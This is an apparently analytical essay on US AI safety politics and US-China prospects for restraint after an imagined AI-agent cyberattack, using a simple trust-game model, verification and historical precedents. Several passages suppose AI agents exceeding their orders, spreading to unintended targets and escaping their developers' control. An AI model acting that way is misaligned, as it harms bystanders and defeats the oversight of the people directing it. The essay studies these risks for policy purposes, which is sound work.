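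Other Senate plans are still in progress. In September senators were discussing a *duty of care*, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models, but it would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In October Senator Cantwell published principles that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

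Supporters outside Congress are fairly varied. Consumer Reports, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and AI safety organisations all signed ARI's September letter asking for binding standards set by the government. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on safety plans, transparency and incident reporting (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)). Congress could extend these laws nationwide without inventing much.

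Having many draft bills can be a weakness. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills to regulate AI or help it grow. The chip measures were few and could pass as part of a defence bill, while supporters of testing still disagreed about who should do it, whether developers should need a licence and what should happen to state laws. Unless they settled those questions quickly after an attack, Congress might pass something simpler that had less to do with safety.

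A deliberate slowdown is the least prepared of the proposals. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act is the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development, but it would leave officials to decide whether to set limits. People who want a halt have public sympathy and plenty of arguments, but the argument that stopping would help the enemy would be strongest just when the policy window opened.

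### How companies use the China argument

AI companies and investors have made that argument for years. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition could make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website paid for by Andreessen's investment firm said that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 OpenAI's suggestions for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, according to Transformer. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

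One episode from 2017 resembles the missile gap. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government to keep up. AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that can do most things people can. One official later decided the claim was only a sales pitch. Transformer argues that China's government has mostly wanted to spread useful AI through its economy. But the House report's evidence on Zhipu suggests that China had nearly caught up in hacking by late 2026, so a claim that China is close behind could be true even if it is self-interested.

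China's rise came up often even at a June 2026 House subcommittee hearing on AI and cyberattacks. Sandra Joyce of Google said there was no "prize for second place in the AI race" (IANS's *AI cyber risks, China concerns dominate US hearing* (2026)). She argued that Chinese hackers' record of getting into critical infrastructure made AI leadership a matter of national security. After an attack that killed two hundred people, she or another executive could make the same argument to a much more frightened audience.

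One weakness of the argument for sacrificing rules to stay ahead, detailed in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), is that it assumes a lead will last, safety rules slow companies down a lot, and going faster makes the country safer on balance. The paper points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two in 13 months. A country that gives up safety tests for a lead of a few months may soon lose the lead as well. Supporters of a race could reply that China closed the gap partly by copying American models, so better protection against copying might make a lead last longer. That is a good reason to improve security, but it has little bearing on whether to skip tests.

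Lobbyists who warn about China do not always win. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but the state later passed a milder AI safety law. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which supporters presented as necessary to beat China, but it never became law.

The companies also disagree with each other. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and calls export controls misguided, while Anthropic wants tighter ones. In September 2026, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". Companies can ask for regulation in general and still oppose rules that would delay their next model, so it isn't clear how many would support the SAFE AI Act after an attack.

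### A changeable president and a new Congress

President Trump's position is hard to predict. When he replaced Biden's AI order in 2025, he treated safeguards as a threat to American technological leadership. On 14 September 2026 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Within three weeks he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

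So an adviser who reached him soon after an attack might matter more than his earlier statements. But his condition about China has been fairly consistent, and it would probably harden if China were the attacker.

The task force gives the president a way to act without Congress. It started work in October with a 120-day deadline and told companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose job exists because of the 9/11 Commission. The six companies that signed September's voluntary accord have promised the task force that they will form internal safety teams by 31 December and have minimum standards for technical controls in place by 31 January. Stan notes that the outside auditors have no deadline. A president who wanted to look tough on AI after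 an attack could turn these promises into demands within days.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. The Republican chairmen who wrote the report on Chinese models will lose their posts, and Cantwell is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee. This should help compulsory testing, because a committee's chair decides which bills get hearings. Democratic control would not stop measures against China. Democratic senators Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim pressed Trump over chip controls when he met Xi Jinping in September (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026)). A testing law would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and a rally effect could make members of his party less willing to defy him.

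Bills that have not passed expire when the old Congress ends on 3 January, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft in December. If the attack came in the second week of January, the act might not yet have a bill number, and the companies' new safety auditors would have been in their jobs for about two weeks.

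## Whether rivals could agree on safety rules after an attack

Congress can require American companies to test their models without any other country's agreement. A slowdown is harder, because many Americans would accept one only if China slowed down too. If China had ordered the January attack, which killed two hundred Americans, each government would have to decide whether to limit its most powerful AI without knowing what the other would do. The American government would have to guess how a state that had just attacked its people would act.

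A simple model shows how rivals might still agree on safety rules after one uses AI to attack the other, though most people would probably expect such an attack to end any chance of an agreement. Rivals have made agreements after frightening events before, but most were narrow.

### A game with two countries

Suppose the United States and China can each either keep to a shared limit on AI or race. The numbers below, which are purely illustrative, show how much the United States values each outcome, and China's values mirror them.

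| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **The United States races** | 3 | 2 |

Both countries like mutual restraint best, but restraining alone is the worst outcome, so each country's choice depends on whether it trusts the other to restrain. Let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China restraining. For the United States, restraint is worth 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3.

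If *p* is 0.7 before the attack, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so the United States narrowly chooses restraint. If the attack cuts *p* to 0.4, restraint is worth 1.6 and racing 2.4, and a race begins. The United States would still prefer mutual restraint but would no longer expect it.

The attack might also convince both governments that racing is dangerous, perhaps because the agents spread to hospitals they had not been told to target. Suppose the value of a race between them falls from 2 to 0.5. Racing is now worth 3*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 2.5*p*, and the threshold drops to 1/3. With *p* at 0.4, restraint is still the better choice, at 1.6 compared with 1.5 for racing.

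Whether a loss of trust starts a race depends on what else people learn from the attack. The prospects for an agreement would be worst if the AI agents did exactly what their officers ordered, because the attack would destroy trust and few people would learn from it that AI is hard to control.

Both governments would also have to learn the lesson. China has generally seen AI as a manageable technology whose benefits outweigh its risks, according to Business Report's *US and China diverge on how best to manage AI’s growing risks*, which summarises a New York Times article. If Beijing still valued a race at 2, its threshold would stay at 2/3 however frightened Washington was, and Washington would have less reason to expect Beijing to show restraint. China's view may be changing, since its universities, companies and government laboratories are doing more research on what AI agents might do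 by themselves.

The model could be most wrong about the value of winning. After the attack, many Americans might want a lead over China more than mutual restraint. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be the better choice whatever China did, so trust would not help. Game theorists call that a *prisoner's dilemma*. The table shows a *trust dilemma*, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does.

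### What inspections would change

Verification means checking that the other side is keeping its promise. It gives a country a chance to react to cheating before it falls too far behind, and it can do this without changing how much anyone values the four outcomes.

Suppose inspectors and satellites have an even chance of catching a secret race early enough for the other country to join it. A country that restrains itself while the other cheats now gets 2 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 1. The cheat gets 2 if caught in time and 3 otherwise, an average of 2.5. Mutual restraint is still worth 4 to each country, and mutual racing 2. If *p* is the probability that the other country restrains itself, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p*. The probability above which restraint is the better choice therefore falls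 from 2/3 to 0.4.

Inspections that caught half of all cheating would therefore be just enough to preserve restraint after the attack, even if nobody had learned from it that racing was dangerous. But the inspections would have to be in place by January. Two governments that had spent years building them might keep them going through a crisis, but it is hard to imagine the same governments designing them in February while one was bombing the other's hackers.

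Inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that help an enemy, and the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is rare. After the January attack, few members of Congress would want Chinese inspectors inside an American data centre.

### The argument that a race defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* makes a much stronger case for restraint. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that the first country to build a superintelligence could defeat any other, including one with nuclear weapons. This is the main argument for racing, and they examine what would follow from it.

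The paper identifies the same dangers as the national security case for slowing down: China might attack before the superintelligence was finished, and the winners of the race might lose control of it or use it against their own government. The paper adds that secrecy would not prevent an attack. If Chinese spies could steal the research, China would keep up, and if they couldn't, China would have more reason to strike before its nuclear weapons stopped protecting it. An advantage large enough to overcome those weapons would also probably require a sudden leap in AI capabilities, which is when developers are most likely to lose control.

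Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries should strongly prefer mutual restraint. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10, a race 1, racing alone 2 and restraining alone 0. By the same calculation as before, a country with those values should restrain if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. A fall in trust from 0.7 to 0.4 would not change its choice. They therefore think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

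They admit that a rational government might still build a superintelligence that it knew to be dangerous. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the two outcomes would be equally disastrous for the United States, it should build one. Fear of superintelligence is therefore not enough to stop either government, and each also needs some reassurance that the other won't build one.

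Satellites and inspectors may not be able to verify compliance with AI safety rules. In a collection of essays by American and Chinese scholars, Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution replied to Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive footprint that makes other weapons easier to control. He pointed out that countries have never agreed on a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention.

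Katzke and Futerman argue that satellites could spot a superintelligence project because it would need enormous data centres. This was more convincing when they wrote it in December 2024. Companies have since built so many huge data centres for ordinary business that seeing another one reveals little about what is running inside. They also concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make a project harder to spot. Whistleblowers, auditors and monitoring devices built into chips might help, but most of these require the other government's permission.

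The argument also has little force for officials who expect AI to bring a large but gradual military advantage, since they have no reason to think a race would be suicidal. Katzke and Futerman themselves expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and they suggest separate agreements on automated cyberwarfare. The agents in the January attack would be AI of this ordinary kind, so Americans would most want rules on the sort of AI that is hardest to control by treaty.

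### When defence looks like preparation for war

Even a purely defensive response could reduce China's trust. After the attack, the United States would surely use its best AI models to find and fix flaws in the controllers that run water plants. Chinese plants use some of the same equipment, so American hackers could use those flaws to break into them. Chinese officials couldn't tell whether the United States planned to do so.

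The security dilemma applies to AI. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when other countries can't tell defence from offence and when offence has the advantage. AI that finds software flaws fits the first condition well. It may also fit the second, at least while utilities take months to install a fix.

Milder security disputes between the United States and China are already under way. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes American restrictions on Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters, imposed on cybersecurity grounds. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. Each government could describe its own steps as sensible caution and the other's as hostile.

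Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that a government may mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and that AI works so fast that officials would have little time to find out which it was. The risk seems greater after January, because Americans would probably treat any failure at a power station as the start of a second attack.

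But the security dilemma mainly explains how countries that mean no harm can become enemies. If China had deliberately cut off the heating in five cities, the Americans would be right to see hostile intent. Better communication would do little about the original attack, and threats might do more to prevent another. The dilemma would matter more in the following months, when each side had to guess whether the other was protecting itself or preparing to attack.

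### An agreement after the theft of 22 million people's records

In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the American government's staff records, revealed that hackers had stolen data on about four million current and former employees. The total later rose to about 22 million people, many of whom had filled in long forms about their debts, drug use and foreign friends to get a security clearance.

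James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect, but the Obama administration did not formally accuse it. The administration did prepare sanctions against Chinese companies that had profited from a different kind of activity, hacking to steal trade secrets. In September a senior Chinese security official flew to Washington for urgent talks. On 25 September, less than four months after news of the theft broke, Presidents Obama and Xi announced an agreement.

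Each government promised not to carry out or knowingly support hacking that stole trade secrets to help its companies. They also agreed to hold regular talks about cybercrime and set up a related hotline. But the agreement did not forbid stealing another government's personnel files, because both countries wanted to keep spying on each other. Clapper had said the United States wouldn't hesitate to do the same if it had the chance.

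The agreement seems to have held fairly well for a while. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in break-ins by groups it believed were Chinese. However, the fall had begun in mid-2014, a year before the agreement. Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese armed forces may explain some of it, as may the American charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. By November 2018, during the trade war, the senior NSA official Rob Joyce was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed.

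Washington got the agreement partly by threatening sanctions, which is a rivalry response. In terms of the two-country game, the threat made cheating less attractive without requiring either side to trust the other more. A president who wanted a deal after the January attack might likewise impose harsh penalties and later offer to lift them.

Two hundred deaths would make such a deal much harder. Nobody died in the 2015 case, and because Obama had not formally accused China, he could welcome Xi to the White House without seeming to forgive the theft. In the imagined scenario, the president has already named the culprit on television.

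### From Cuba to the test ban

The Cuban missile crisis is a more hopeful precedent. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, after Soviet officials had assured the Americans they were sending no offensive weapons. After 13 days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

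During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy in readable form. The following June, the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a teleprinter hotline. In August 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

Kennedy had just caught the Soviet government lying to him, so he can't have trusted it much. The crisis seems to have changed how dangerous both leaders thought it was to carry on as before, which corresponds to the fall from 2 to 0.5 in the game. The test ban negotiations, under way since 1958, also helped because diplomats already had drafts to work from.

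The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on inspections. The Soviet Union offered two or three a year, and the United States wanted at least seven. Each side could detect atmospheric tests from outside the other's territory, so they could ban those without inspections. Both countries kept testing underground. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, and the Soviet stockpile of warheads grew roughly tenfold over the next two decades. Still, the treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, and the hotline between Washington and Moscow stayed in use after the Soviet Union collapsed.

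The comparison with the January attack is seriously flawed because the Cuban missile crisis was a near miss that frightened both leaders. Soviet forces shot down one American plane and killed its pilot, but neither side fired a missile at a city, and Kennedy chose not to retaliate. A successful attack frightens mainly the victim, and Chinese leaders might look at five American cities without power and conclude that the attack had gone well.

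The January attack would be more like the Cuban missile crisis if the agents then spread to Chinese water plants, or if American retaliation brought the United States and China close to nuclear war. Chinese leaders would then have their own reasons to want limits. This would be a terrible way to get a treaty, and the two countries might not be as lucky as the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1962.

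### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

By late 2026 the US and Chinese governments were at least talking about AI. Xiao points out that they had held one official dialogue on it in May 2024 and then none for more than two years. Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

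On 20 September, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed a system for the United States and China to warn each other of AI incidents. Negotiators kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026), which probably made it easier to accept. Less than a week later, Xi's visit to Washington ended with an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

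The United States and China used different terms for the subject of their talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The Chinese government's announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still used "AI".

More importantly, the governments have not said what counts as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of mid-November, they had also not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in charge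 of them. Exchanging advice on testing would be useful, but it would not oblige either country to test models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump named "super intelligence", along with farm products and energy, as an area for closer cooperation. They agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", but Xinhua's account mentions no new rule on AI. At the wider summit, Trump rejected robust regulation, including global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). By the next day, analysts were warning that new American curbs on AI chips could strain the truce (CNA's *Warm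 embrace, fragile truce* (2026)).

Xi sounds keener on international rules than Trump, but he has given few details. In July he promoted a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, which Chatham House described as a way for China to counterbalance American influence over AI rules. Xiao complains that Beijing has set out no clear public agenda for its talks with Washington, leaving the Americans to propose most of it.

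Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both also see AI as valuable for global competition. She was describing a fairly friendly period. After the attack, the first test would be whether Beijing answered an American message. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China had already cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022, and the two countries did not agree to resume them until November 2023.

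### Rules against other people's attacks

Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, thinks the next Congress needs a continuing dialogue with China about AI. He argued in November that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want "rogue AI agents hacking their systems and their ..." any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*).

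He is surely right about rogue agents. But in the January attack, the agents hacking American water authorities would be working for the Chinese government. The two countries share an interest in stopping terrorists, criminals and runaway AI, but that doesn't mean either wants to give up its ability to attack the other.

Most proposals for cooperation deal with the easier problem, which is misuse by groups outside government. Chan suggests common safety guidelines for AI models, so that criminals can't switch to the country whose models have the weakest safeguards. He also wants the two governments to share information about people who try to misuse AI and to set up an emergency line in case a terrorist group disguises its attack as the work of one of them. Xiao suggests emergency contact points, a list of infrastructure that both sides would protect, and voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable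 AI-enabled cyber activities. Xiao presents the lists as a way to prevent misuse by groups outside government, though the two governments could also apply them to themselves.

Some safety rules, such as those against misuse by third parties, might survive the January attack because they require little trust between China and the United States. China is safer if its companies' models refuse to help terrorists and are tested for whether they will escape their developers' control, even if American companies do nothing. Each government could keep such rules for its own sake, and the other would benefit without having to believe any promises.

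An attack would be more likely to stop rivals from sharing information. Few American officials would send China a list of flaws in water-plant software if China had used such flaws to kill people. They might still share a terrorist's name or a warning that an AI agent had escaped, since those would be less useful for another attack.

The incident channel could matter most in the first ten days, before the president's speech. Washington could ask whether Chinese agents had escaped, and an innocent Chinese government could help to stop them. A guilty one could try to avoid retaliation by claiming that they had escaped. American officials would have little reason to believe this unless they saw logs or watched the agents being shut down. Proof of an escape would matter a great deal, because the players in RAND's exercises wanted to work with China only if a rogue AI was responsible.

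### Rules on the two countries' own attacks

The United States and China already have a voluntary rule against attacks like the one in January. In July 2015 a United Nations group that included American and Chinese experts agreed that a state should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure. Obama and Xi welcomed the group's report when they announced their agreement that September. But the rule doesn't clearly forbid hackers from breaking in and waiting to do damage later.

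American agencies say that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had access to water, energy and transport networks for years, apparently to prepare for disrupting them during a conflict. China denies this. If China then carried out the January attack, it would break a promise it had already made, and Americans would have little trust in a second promise in the same words.

A ban on such attacks is also hard to check. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't detect malware, which fits on a memory stick. The best evidence that the other side is complying is that water systems keep running, and that becomes less reassuring in a crisis over Taiwan, when the temptation to cheat is greatest. Enforcement would probably have to depend mostly on the threat of retaliation.

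Narrower promises may be more realistic. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement didn't provide for inspections or require either country to give up anything it was known to want. A similar promise to keep a human in charge of any cyberattack on power or water systems would be equally hard to verify, and it wouldn't have prevented the January attack if officers had approved every target. But it might reduce the risk of AI agents exceeding their orders, which both governments have reason to fear.

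Agreement on safety rules would be much more likely if the attacker were not China. If Iran had ordered the attack, for example, the United States and China would still build most of the world's strongest models, and Washington's trust in Beijing need not fall from 0.7 to 0.4. Both governments could treat the deaths as proof of what a third country might do with AI, and Walkinshaw's argument would apply almost as he made it. But if Iran had used a Chinese model, Washington might punish China as the supplier, even though it would need China's help to keep Iran from getting another.
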